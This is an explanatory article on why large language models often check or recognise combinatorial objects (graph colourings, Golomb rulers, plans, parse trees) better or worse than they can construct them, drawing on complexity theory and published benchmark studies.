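# Recognising and constructing combinatorial objects: the gap between discriminative and generative performance in large language models

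## What is the difference between recognising an object and constructing one?

A combinatorial object is a finite arrangement that has to satisfy exact conditions. One example is a school timetable in which no teacher may be in two rooms at once. Another is a colouring of a graph. A graph is a set of points, or vertices, some of which are joined by lines, or edges, and a colouring is valid when the two ends of every edge differ in colour. Researchers often give such problems to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chat assistants, because a short program can check the answers. A user may show the model a finished timetable and ask whether it works, ask whether any working timetable exists, or ask the model to produce one. A model can do well on the first two requests and badly on the third.

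An instance is one concrete problem, such as colouring a particular graph with three colours. A witness is an object that satisfies every condition of the instance, which proves that a solution exists. Checking means judging whether a given object satisfies the conditions. Deciding existence means answering whether a witness exists, without having to show one. "Recognition" covers both checking and deciding existence, since each ends in a yes-or-no answer. Constructing means producing a witness.

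### Three tasks on one ruler

A Golomb ruler is a set of marks at whole-number positions in which every pair of marks is a different distance apart. Engineers use these rulers to space radio antennas. In one instance of the problem, the ruler must have five marks, with the first at 0 and the last at 11, and one candidate is 0, 1, 4, 9, 11.

Five marks make ten pairs. The distances from 0 are 1, 4, 9 and 11. From 1 they are 3, 8 and 10, from 4 they are 5 and 7, and from 9 there is only 2. No distance repeats, so the candidate is a witness. The check took ten subtractions and a scan for duplicates. The number of subtractions grows only quadratically, since n marks need n(n−1)/2, or 378 for a ruler with 28 marks.

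Readers can try construction themselves by finding, with pencil and paper, another five-mark ruler of length 11 that is not the first one read backwards. The condition is still that all ten distances differ, but it doesn't show where to put a mark. Most people place a few marks, run into a repeated distance and start moving marks around. Random guessing succeeds for four of the 120 possible placements, and the odds fall quickly for longer rulers. The limit on length makes this hard. Without it, anyone can write down 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep roughly doubling.

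Deciding whether an object exists is different again. For length 11 the answer is yes, and the ruler above is proof. For length 10 the answer is no, and although that answer is a single word, justifying it requires ruling out every candidate, because no single object can show that none exists. Five marks give ten distances, none longer than 10, so every distance from 1 to 10 would have to occur exactly once. A distance of 9 requires a mark at 1 or at 9, and we can assume it is at 1, since the other case is its mirror image. A distance of 8 then requires a mark at 8, because a mark at 2 or at 9 would repeat a distance. The one remaining mark would have to supply 3, 4, 5 and 6, and no free position does.

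A model can answer yes or no without justifying its answer, and random guessing scores 50% on average on a test with equal numbers of yes and no instances. To avoid rewarding guesses, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask models for a witness in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, a benchmark of 25 hard combinatorial problems.

### What P versus NP does and does not imply

The standard theory of this divide centres on NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short witnesses that are quick to check. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) formally defines a problem as belonging to NP if there is a checking procedure M such that the answer to instance x is yes exactly when M accepts the pair (x, w) for some string w, the witness. Both the length of w and the running time of M may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the length of x.

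Some problems in NP are easy, because NP includes P, the class of problems that a computer can decide in polynomial time. The candidates for hard problems are the NP-complete ones. Every problem in NP reduces to each of them, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Three-colouring a graph is NP-complete, as is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. Nobody has shown that finding shortest Golomb rulers is NP-complete, so graph colouring is the better example when the theory matters.

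P versus NP is the question of whether the two classes are the same. If they are, searching for a solution is never much harder than verifying one, as Vadhan's (2021) lecture notes, *The P vs. NP Problem*, explain. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, but no one has proved it. Some papers on language models overstate what has been proved. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) describes generating a solution as "provably harder" than checking one for many problems, and attributes this to P versus NP. For problems in NP, the proof depends on assuming that P ≠ NP.

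P ≠ NP, if true, implies very little about how one model will perform on one small graph. It concerns how running time grows in the worst case as instances get larger without limit. Every fast method must fail on some instances, but it may succeed on nearly all the ones people care about. Aaronson answers the complaint that this is too abstract by noting that polynomial-time problems are usually fast to solve in practice. That is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't establish a limit at ten vertices. A ten-vertex graph has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to assign three colours, and a laptop can try them all in a moment, so a model that fails on such a graph fails for some other reason. Aaronson also notes that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation and quite plausibly human brains as well, so it cannot explain why a language model fails where a conventional solver (a program that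 finds witnesses or proves that none exist) succeeds.

A model's success at constructing objects is also not evidence that P = NP, even if the model colours every fifty-vertex graph in a test. And a proof that P = NP might come with an algorithm far too slow to use.

### From deciding to constructing

For many problems, a procedure that perfectly decides whether an object exists can also be used to construct one, even though deciding existence looks like a much smaller task. The method, called a search-to-decision reduction, fixes one piece of the object at a time and uses that procedure after each step to check whether the partial object can still be completed.

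Suppose, for example, that a program always correctly determines whether a graph has a valid three-colouring. The program accepts only graphs, so the choice to colour vertex A red has to be encoded in the graph. Khuller and Vazirani, in *Planar Graph Coloring is Not Self-Reducible, Assuming P ≠ NP*, do this by adding a palette of three vertices, each joined to the other two. Any valid colouring gives these vertices different colours, so they can stand for red, green and blue. To fix A as red, we delete A and join the red palette vertex to each of A's neighbours, so that none of them can be red. The new graph has one vertex fewer, and we can use the same program to check whether it has a three-colouring.

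Suppose a graph has four vertices, A, B, C and D, with edges between every pair except A and D. The builder colours A red, and the decider answers yes. If the builder then colours D green, the decider answers no. A and D share no edge, but B and C would both have to be blue, and they do share one. If the builder colours D red instead, the decider answers yes, and B can be green and C blue. The builder never has to look ahead, because the decider checks whether each partial colouring can be completed.

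The same idea applies to many problems besides colouring. Aaronson states it for any witness, written as a string of bits and recovered one bit at a time, and proves that if P = NP, then finding witnesses is easy for every problem in NP.

With three colours, the builder needs at most two questions per vertex, because if two colours fail the third must work. A ten-vertex graph that has a colouring therefore takes at most twenty questions. If the decider is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all twenty answers are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% accuracy the chance is 82%, and raising it to 95% requires a decider that is right about 99.7% of the time. These figures slightly understate the builder's chance of success, since a mistaken "no" may only steer it towards a different valid colouring. A mistaken "yes", however, commits it to a graph that has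 no valid colouring. The builder can check the finished colouring and start over if it fails, but this helps only if the decider's errors vary from run to run.

The reduction also requires each partly fixed instance to be a question of the same kind, one that the decider can answer. This property is called self-reducibility. The ruler problem, as posed above, does not obviously have it, because a decider whose only inputs are a number of marks and a length cannot be used to check whether 0, 1, 4 can be completed.

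Khuller and Vazirani found a cleaner failure in planar graphs, which can be drawn on a page without crossing edges. Every planar graph can be coloured with four colours, so a program that always prints "yes" is a perfect decider for planar four-colouring, but its answers don't help anyone find a colouring. Adding palette edges does not help, because they can create crossings and make the graph non-planar. No cleverer way of fixing vertices will work either, unless P = NP. If a self-reducible problem has a fast decider, it also has a fast method for finding the first solution in dictionary order. Suppose we attach one extra vertex to each vertex of a planar graph and number the extra vertices first. In the first four-colouring in dictionary order, the extra vertices all get colour 1 exactly when the original graph can be coloured with the other three colours. Deciding whether it can is NP-hard,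 meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Fast algorithms do exist for finding *some* four-colouring of a planar graph, but they don't rely on the decider.

Factoring is the more familiar exception. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, so, as Vadhan points out, the existence question is trivial, while finding the factors of a large number may be very hard. *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1991) constructs an NP problem for which search does not reduce to decision, under an assumption about much larger running times. The reduction always exists for NP-complete problems.

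On a problem like three-colouring, a reliable method for deciding whether a solution exists can also be used to construct one, with some extra existence questions. So if a model scores well on existence questions but poorly on construction, either its answers are unreliable on partly fixed instances or it is not carrying out the construction procedure. The first is quite possible even with a high score, because a rough feature such as the number of edges can predict whether a random graph is colourable without settling the matter for any particular graph. Skill at checking does not similarly imply an ability to construct, because even a perfect checker judges only complete candidates, and rejecting one need not rule out any other.

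### Two meanings of "discriminative" and "generative"

Work on language models often calls recognition discriminative and construction generative. Both words also have an older meaning in machine learning, which causes confusion.

In the older sense, "discriminative" and "generative" describe two ways of building a classifier. Let x be an email and y the label "spam" or "not spam". A discriminative classifier models p(y|x), the probability of the label given the email. A generative classifier models p(x, y), the joint probability of emails and labels, and uses Bayes' rule to find the label. Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with naive Bayes, its standard generative counterpart. Logistic regression had the lower error given enough data, but naive Bayes could approach its own, higher error with far fewer examples.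 Both kinds of classifier output a label and don't have to write an email, so both are doing recognition in the newer sense.

The newer contrast is about what the task demands. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call free-form answering generative and multiple choice discriminative, because in multiple choice the model only has to separate a correct option from wrong ones. They trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, where chance is 10%. So part of a model's score on a recognition test can come from the options alone.

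A language model is generative in the older sense because it learns a probability distribution over text, even when it is only recognising an object and its whole answer is the word "valid". Davidson and colleagues connect the two senses on the grounds that learning a boundary between classes is generally easier than learning a full joint distribution. They also separate computational gaps, such as those in colouring and scheduling, from factual ones, where a model confirms that Paris is the capital of France more readily than it recalls the name. In their experiments, the factual gap tended to close as training on the fact continued. This does not imply that the gap would close for a search problem, where the witness for a new instance may appear nowhere in the training data.

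### Writing one token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) describes how they produce text one token at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the system draws one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. For a prompt x, the probability of a complete answer with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is the product of the probabilities of each token given the text before it: p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂), continuing to the last token.

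A model can therefore also score a text that someone else wrote. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this does not make generation and recognition a single ability, partly because a probability is not a structural analysis. That objection applies only to the raw probability, since a model can also write out a check in words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a stronger reason to treat the two as separate. They trained a small model on pairs of vertex orderings, one of which formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and scored each ordering by how much its probability had risen relative to the untrained model. The scores picked out the true cycle in 99.3% of pairs from unseen graphs, yet the model did not generate a single correct cycle. This can happen if, for example, a correct cycle starts with a probability of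 one in a trillion and training multiplies that by ten, while barely changing the probabilities of wrong orderings. The scores then rank the correct cycle above every wrong ordering, but sampling will still almost never produce it.

The order of writing also matters. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of documents that state a large number and then its two prime factors. These are easy to produce by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right must write the number before the factors. If it could reproduce the distribution of such documents faithfully, a user could make it factor any such number by typing in the first half of the sentence. So if factoring is hard, no efficient token-by-token model can come close to the right distribution once the numbers are large enough. *Guaranteed Generation from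 Large Language Models* contains a related theorem. It shows that if P ≠ NP, there are conditions that are quick to test but for which no efficient token-by-token generator produces exactly the outputs that pass. Neither result sets a limit for small instances.

But early commitment can hurt on a small instance too. Suppose a model starts its answer to the ruler problem with 0, 1, 3. The distances so far are 1, 2 and 3, all different, so no rule has been broken, yet no five-mark ruler of length 11 begins that way. (The second ruler is 0, 2, 7, 8, 11.) A person could erase the 3, but a model can only add tokens to the end. It has to write that 3 fails and then try again, with the abandoned marks still part of the text from which it computes the next token. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) establishes that this is enough in principle, because a model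 that keeps appending symbols and reading them back can carry out any computation a computer can. In practice, a model without outside tools has to use its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards its answer, to record each choice, notice a dead end and return to an earlier position.

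## How reliably do models check, and when is checking as hard as constructing?

In the first careful tests on combinatorial problems, models' criticisms of proposed answers were usually wrong, even though checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Checking a graph colouring, for example, takes only one comparison per edge. Many systems have a model propose an answer, criticise it and try again, which helps only if the criticism is usually right.

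### GPT-4 as a checker of colourings and plans

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, generated 100 random planar graphs with 10 to 17 vertices and an average of 24 edges. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to colour the graphs and to judge colourings of them. For the judging test, they prepared five colourings of each graph. The first was correct and used as few colours as possible. The second was the same except that one vertex was changed to match a neighbour. The third gave neighbouring vertices different colours but used an extra colour, which made it wrong because the prompt also asked whether the number of colours was minimal. The fourth assigned colours at random, and the fifth was one of GPT-4's own earlier attempts.

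GPT-4 accepted 2 of the 100 correct colourings. Across all 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct, it accepted 30, and 25 of those were wrong. In 72 of its 100 verdicts on correct colourings, it reported an edge between two vertices of the same colour that the graph did not contain. It did better on the random colourings, which had about seven bad edges each, because a bad edge it guessed was more likely to exist.

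Models check unreliably partly because accepting a candidate takes more work than rejecting it. One bad edge is enough to reject a colouring. To accept a colouring, a model must check every edge without wrongly flagging any. A checker that wrongly flags 15% of good edges, independently, will pass a correct colouring of a 24-edge graph only about 2% of the time, which is roughly GPT-4's rate.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), a follow-up, added three tasks. The Game of 24 requires combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Blocksworld requires planning a series of legal moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning task with the names disguised; one action, for example, becomes "succumb". The first two columns of figures below give GPT-4's errors on prepared candidates. The other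 three give the share of 100 problems solved in a single attempt, in a loop of up to 15 rounds with GPT-4 as its own critic, and in the same loop with a sound checker. The sound checker is a program that is always right, and here it indicated only whether the answer was correct.

| Task | Correct candidates rejected | Wrong candidates accepted | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-criticism | Solved with a sound checker |
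|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

GPT-4 was worse at checking colourings than its overall accuracy suggests. It judged 72.4% of them correctly, but rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%. Of the colourings it accepted, 17% were correct, compared with 24% of the whole set, so a colouring it accepted was less likely to be correct than one picked at random. In Blocksworld, the one task on which self-criticism helped, 67% of the plans it accepted were correct, compared with 31% of the whole set.

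Checking a plan takes the same steps in both versions of Blocksworld, since only the names differ, yet GPT-4 rejected 15% of correct plans in the original version and 97% in the renamed one. The amount of computation needed for checking can't explain this difference. Stechly and colleagues argue that the classical reason for expecting checking to be easier than constructing doesn't apply to a system that mostly retrieves things resembling its training data. The Blocksworld results fit this view, but GPT-4 may instead follow the right procedure and make mistakes because the words are unfamiliar. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

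A model that fails to recognise a correct answer can discard it. In the 2023 colouring loop, GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the 100 graphs but, as its own critic, recognised none of them. In 39 cases it reported a nonexistent error and replaced the colouring with a worse one. The other correct colouring came in the last round, so it became the final answer. When Stechly and colleagues used a sound checker to decide when to stop, the score rose to about 40%.

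In the 2024 colouring runs, the sound checker helped mainly by ending the run once a colouring was correct. GPT-4 solved 38% of the graphs when the checker reported only "wrong", 37% when it named the first bad edge and 34% when it listed them all. GPT-4 solved 40% when it made fifteen separate attempts without feedback and the checker picked out any correct one. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 68% from fifteen separate attempts. The Blocksworld figures do not support Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the content of criticism matters little.

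### Choosing among one's own answers

A checking score and a construction score are hard to compare, because guessing alone can earn half marks on a yes-or-no test. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, put the two abilities on one scale by having a model answer the same question several times. The generation score is the average quality of an answer drawn at random from these. The model then sees all the answers and picks the one it thinks best, and the discrimination score is the quality of its picks. If one answer in four is right, the generation score is 25%, and a model that always picks the right answer gets a discrimination score of 100%. If none is right, both scores are zero.

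The study tested 14 models on school arithmetic, trivia, truthful question answering and instruction following, comparing scores for answers drawn at random with scores for answers the model chose. Choosing gave a statistically significant advantage in only two comparisons, both small and both on trivia. Scores rose from 53.2% to 56.4% for LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from Meta, and from 67.1% to 69.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some models chose worse than chance. On arithmetic, the chat version of LLaMA-2 70B scored 42.5% when an answer was drawn at random and 36.6% when it chose for itself. Extra examples in the prompt and written-out reasoning did not reliably change these results.

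A difference near zero shows only that the model's choice was about as good as a random draw, not that checking and constructing are equally hard. Sometimes there was little room for improvement. GPT-4-turbo already scored 93.6% on arithmetic, so even perfect judgement could have added at most 6.4 points, and its actual choices added 0.7. The wrong answers in the pool were also the model's own, so they tended to be hard for it to tell from correct answers. When Jiang and colleagues replaced them with cruder errors, such as numbers a hundred times too large, the advantage of discrimination over generation grew on both tasks they tried.

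Jiang and colleagues also tested two models that were not originally trained only to predict the next token. For Flan-T5-XXL, which learned to fill in missing text, choosing raised the trivia score from 28.7% to 34.5%. Training on next-token prediction may therefore help models produce answers more than it helps them judge answers. But the Flan models also learned from different data, and the researchers warn against a firm conclusion.

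None of the four tasks involves producing a combinatorial object. To judge whether a trivia answer is right, a model needs roughly the same knowledge it would need to answer the question, and no quick test can replace that knowledge. The result is therefore better evidence about whether models can improve by using their own judgement than about whether they can check a combinatorial object such as a timetable.

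### Later models on proofs and puzzles

Newer models are much better at checking mathematics. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 58% of them correct, counting a step as wrong if it followed from an earlier mistake.

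Each of the three models then judged the steps of its own solutions. On almost every problem, the model agreed with the experts' judgments on a larger share of steps than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a checker that marks every step "correct" agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are correct, so its checking score equals the model's solving score. To score higher, a model only has to flag more incorrect steps than correct ones.

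Balanced accuracy, another of their measures, averages the share of correct steps that a checker accepts and the share of wrong steps that it rejects, so a checker that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Across all the solutions, GPT-5 reached 86.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 70.6%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, reached 56.2%. The weak checkers accepted nearly every step, whereas GPT-4 had rejected nearly every colouring. The form of the errors probably contributes to this difference. A proof with a gap can still read smoothly, and one open model accepted a general claim that the solution had established for only a single input. In a colouring, a model that fails to track the edges can wrongly report a clash between any two vertices of the same colour.

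In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks to measure what a checker adds to the model it checks. Each model judged its own solutions, those of models from the same family and those of models from other families. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems, and its checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 36 correct and 18 wrong, so two thirds of the accepted answers are correct and the gain is 27 points. If the checker accepts 60% of wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 10 points.

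Gains from checking were largest when the checker came from a different family and smallest when a model checked itself. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it resembled what they would have written. Training models to reason made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but better at judging other families' answers. Self-checking adds little partly because some models already check their work while writing a solution. The authors searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3, an Alibaba model family trained to reason, and 73% of outputs from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model that has already caught the errors it can catch gains little from checking again, so a small gain from self-checking does not necessarily mean that the model checks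 poorly.

### Why these results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Lu and colleagues found that checking brought larger gains on Sudoku, competition mathematics, school arithmetic and 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions) than on tests of factual or specialist knowledge. A model can check a proposed Sudoku grid row by row, however hard the grid was to find, but has no such procedure for a claim about chemistry. This matches Davidson and colleagues' distinction between computational and factual gaps, and helps explain why Jiang and colleagues, whose tasks relied heavily on knowledge, saw so little benefit from choosing.

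A quick checking procedure helps only a model that uses it. Lu and colleagues found that checking brought smaller gains on some tasks, including matrix multiplication, and attributed this to the lack of a shortcut for verifying the product, although Freivalds' test provides one. The test multiplies a random vector by the two original matrices in turn and compares the result with the proposed product times the same vector. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices, and a few repetitions make it very unlikely that an error goes undetected. A model that instead checks by recomputing every entry does as much work as it would to construct the product.

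The models also differ, as GPT-4 in 2023 came before models trained to write long reasoning traces, and careful checking is largely a matter of working through many conditions without losing track. Pandit and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning with gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. Moving from low to high effort raised its score for judging steps from 61.5 to 74.6 out of 100, on a scale that penalises checkers that favour one verdict. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, combining up to 16 hasty verdicts by majority vote gave almost no improvement, since voting does not help when most of the attempts skip the same step.

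Errors by weaker models are also easier to catch. In the olympiad study, all three checkers identified Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes more easily than those of the two stronger models. A test built from damaged or random candidates can therefore overstate how well a model will catch its own errors, unless the model's main mistake when checking is to reject correct candidates, as GPT-4's was on colourings.

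From this evidence, we can be fairly confident that current reasoning models check better than GPT-4 did, at least where the conditions are explicit and few enough to go through one by one. Neither of the later studies tested graph colouring, so neither shows how much the 2023 failure has shrunk, and the 3SAT and Sudoku results are the closest substitute.

### When a verdict requires a search

So far, every candidate has been a complete object that a short procedure could test. But a "no" to an existence question, as with the ruler of length 10, is a claim about every possible candidate.

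Some graphs do have a short proof that three colours are not enough. Four vertices that are all joined to one another need four colours, so pointing out such a group is a proof. But a graph can lack such a group and still have no three-colouring. One example is a ring of five vertices, each also joined to a sixth vertex in the middle. The middle vertex takes one colour, which leaves two for the ring. Those two would have to alternate, which is impossible around a ring with an odd number of vertices. Some larger graphs have no three-colouring even though they contain no simple pattern like these, and a solver may then have to rule out whole families of colourings. If every graph without a three-colouring had a short, quickly checkable proof that none exists, then so would every "no" answer to every problem in NP. Most theorists doubt that such proofs always exist, though nobody has proved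 it impossible.

A model asked to construct something also has to notice that it may not exist. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, using science questions that contained a fatal flaw, such as a false premise or a missing quantity. Qwen2.5-72B found a problem 95.0% of the time when asked whether a question had one, but objected only 10.8% of the time when simply asked to answer. The figures for GPT-4 were 88.1% and 34.9%. Because every question was faulty, the test couldn't measure false alarms, and a model that always objected would have scored 100%. The low figures still show that a model may not use an ability to spot flaws unless prompted to.

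#### Refuting a wrong algorithm

Checking a program means judging whether it gives the right output for every possible input. To show that it doesn't, a checker has to construct a counterexample, an input that produces a wrong output. For example, a program might make change by always taking the largest coin that fits. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, it uses the fewest possible coins for every amount from 1 to 5, but for 6 it pays 4 + 1 + 1 when 3 + 3 would do. Anyone can confirm the failure once they are given the number 6, but finding that number requires some idea of where the method fails.

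Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, built a test from 324 incorrect programs submitted to Codeforces, a programming competition site. The model saw each program and the problem it was meant to solve, and had to write code that printed a valid input on which the program failed. The researchers then ran the faulty program and a correct one on that input and compared the outputs.

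OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, found counterexamples for 8.6% of the programs, for 8.9% after seeing worked examples, and for only 9.3% even with access to the correct program. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, found them for 5.8%, and for 8.6% when it could run code. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues estimated that o3-mini could solve 48.7% of the same problems from scratch, and R1 44.0%.

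The two figures are not strictly comparable. The estimate of problems solved comes from the models' competition ratings and the difficulty of the problems, not from running the models on them. The researchers also chose faulty programs that were hard to break, favouring those that had passed many tests and discarding 58 of 403 because randomly generated inputs exposed the error. They left out the easiest problems too, though this also lowers the estimate of problems solved. Still, the gap is large, and there is a good reason to expect one. Someone who solves a problem can choose the method they understand best, whereas someone who refutes a solution must find where another person's method fails, and knowing a correct method does not reveal where that is.

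Prompting the models to search for counterexamples with random inputs did not raise the reasoning models' overall success rates, but it did find counterexamples to programs that their other attempts had failed to break. For o3-mini, these made up a further 6% of the programs. When a search produced an invalid counterexample, it was usually because the model had made an error in the slow but simple reference program it wrote for comparison. These models date from early 2025, so their success rates should not be taken as a limit on current models.

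#### Deciding whether a string fits a grammar

A context-free grammar is a set of replacement rules that generates strings of symbols. For example, under the rule S → A B, S can become A followed by B, and other rules turn A and B into further symbols or into words of the final string. A string belongs to the grammar's language if some sequence of replacements turns S into it. The witness is a parse tree, which records the replacements. The model is given the string but not the tree, so checking whether the string belongs requires finding a tree or showing that none exists.

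With rules of this form, a string of 50 words has about 5 × 10²⁶ possible tree shapes. A conventional parser avoids trying each one by filling in a table. It works out which symbols can generate each word, then each pair of neighbouring words, then each group of three, and so on, reusing the earlier entries. With 50 words and 500 rules, this takes at most about ten million elementary steps. So the problem is in P and easy for a computer, although the working is far too long to write out in full. With ten words and the same rules, the table takes at most about 80,000 steps, and a careful reader could skip most of them because few rules apply to any one group.

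In spring 2025, Petty, Hu and colleagues tested eight models for *RELIC*, using newly generated grammars with up to 500 such rules and strings of up to 50 symbols. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, at 70.4%, where guessing would score 50%. The others ranged from 63.4% down to about chance. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, with the sharpest drop starting somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, and every model was at or below chance on the largest grammars.

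On small cases, the GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning the researchers could read, often split the string in each possible way and followed the rules to a correct tree. On longer strings, they increasingly argued from irrelevant features, such as the string's length or whether it contained a particular symbol. A correct method needs more steps as strings get longer, but the models' responses peaked at around a tenth of the permitted length and then got shorter. Responses from o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini followed the same curve, so Petty and colleagues infer that these models had also switched to guessing, although OpenAI does not release their full reasoning. This inference is reasonable, but response length alone can't show which shortcut a model took.

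Training two small models on grammars, strings and correct answers did not significantly improve their performance, which suggests that misunderstanding the instructions was not their main problem. A yes-or-no answer also gives a model no partial parse to learn from.

### When constructing is easier than checking

Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure, provides a case in which checking is harder than constructing. In a complete graph, an edge joins every pair of vertices. A clique is a set of vertices together with all the edges between them. The task is to colour each edge of a complete graph red or blue so that no clique of k vertices has edges of only one colour.

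An argument that Paul Erdős published in 1947 shows that tossing a coin for each edge almost always works if the graph has n = 2^(k/2) vertices. A particular set of k vertices has k(k−1)/2 edges. The chance that they are all red is 2^(−k(k−1)/2), and the chance that they are all blue is the same, so the chance of a single colour is 2^(1−k(k−1)/2). There are at most n^k/k! such sets. The chance that at least one of them has a single colour cannot exceed the number of sets times the chance for each:

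(n^k / k!) × 2^(1−k(k−1)/2) = 2^(1+k/2) / k!

The two sides are equal because n^k is 2^(k²/2), which cancels most of the second factor. The remaining expression shrinks quickly as k grows, because k! grows much faster than 2^(k/2).

For k = 20, the graph has 1,024 vertices and 523,776 edges. A program can colour it with one coin toss per edge in well under a second, and the chance that the result contains a single-coloured clique of 20 vertices is less than one in a quadrillion. To confirm directly that a colouring has no such clique, a checker would have to examine all of the roughly 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 vertices.

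A better checker would build up sets one vertex at a time and abandon each as soon as it contained both colours. Almost every set fails early, which leaves several hundred billion partial sets to visit. The size of the full list therefore exaggerates the difficulty of checking. A computer could do this smaller search, but it is still far more work than tossing the coins. The advantage of construction also depends on knowing that the colouring came from coin tosses. If someone presents a colouring without saying how they made it, the probability argument no longer applies, and the checker has to do the search.

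This is consistent with the theory of NP, where checking is quick by definition, because a Ramsey colouring is not the kind of witness the definition requires. A single-coloured clique would be a short proof that a colouring is bad, but a good colouring comes with no short proof that it is good. Whether checking is easier than constructing depends on the conditions, because testing a rule about each edge is quick but testing one about every set of 20 vertices is slow.

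### The Generative AI Paradox

Outside combinatorics, some researchers have argued that AI models are generally better at producing answers than at understanding them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) puts forward the hypothesis that when a person and a model produce equally good answers to a task, the person understands the task substantially better.

The experiments compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human participants on 13 language datasets that covered dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension and common sense. For each task, the model wrote a response, which people judged as acceptable or not, and separately picked the right response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat the humans at writing but lost to them at picking, and on 7 datasets both models did. Accuracy at picking depended heavily on the wrong options. GPT-4 picked the correct summary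 of a news article 100% of the time when the other options were about unrelated subjects, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

In a further experiment, the models answered questions about text they had just written and made frequent errors. People who read the same text did better. The comparison with human authors here depends on the researchers' assumption that people can answer simple questions about their own writing.

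This leaves room for the opposite gap in combinatorial problems. The hypothesis requires only that a model's understanding fall short of what its writing would imply in a person, so the model's writing score can still be lower than its picking score. In the paper's image experiments, the models were less accurate at generating images than at selecting them. The kind of task also matters. A conversation has many acceptable continuations, so a fluent model has a good chance of producing one. In the ruler problem, only four of the 120 placements work, and fluency doesn't help a model find them.

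*The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) extended the question to models that grade answers. In one example, GPT-4 answers a question correctly and then, as a grader, marks the same answer wrong. The 2023 experiments had included a known correct answer among the options, but a model trying to improve its own work has no guarantee that any of its attempts is right. Jiang and colleagues instead had models choose among their own attempts, without a human baseline, and found that they were not reliably better at selecting answers than at producing them, or vice versa.

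## Why does guessing and checking fail as the search space grows?

If a program can check candidates without error, the simplest way to construct an object is by trial and error, proposing complete candidates until one passes. A failed candidate rules out only itself. The search space is the set of all candidates, valid or not, and how long the search takes depends on how many of them are witnesses.

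### Guessing the shortest rulers

If each guess succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then T guesses all fail with probability (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T

When p is small, an even chance of success takes about 0.69/p guesses, so halving p doubles the work.

The table applies the formula to the shortest Golomb rulers with five to eight marks. The two end marks stay fixed, and a candidate is any choice of positions for the marks between them.

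| Marks | Length | Distances to check | Candidates | Witnesses | Guesses for an even chance | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 10 | 120 | 4 | 21 | almost 100% |
| 6 | 17 | 15 | 1,820 | 8 | 158 | 99% |
| 7 | 25 | 21 | 42,504 | 10 | 2,946 | 21% |
| 8 | 34 | 28 | 1,107,568 | 2 | about 384,000 | 0.2% |

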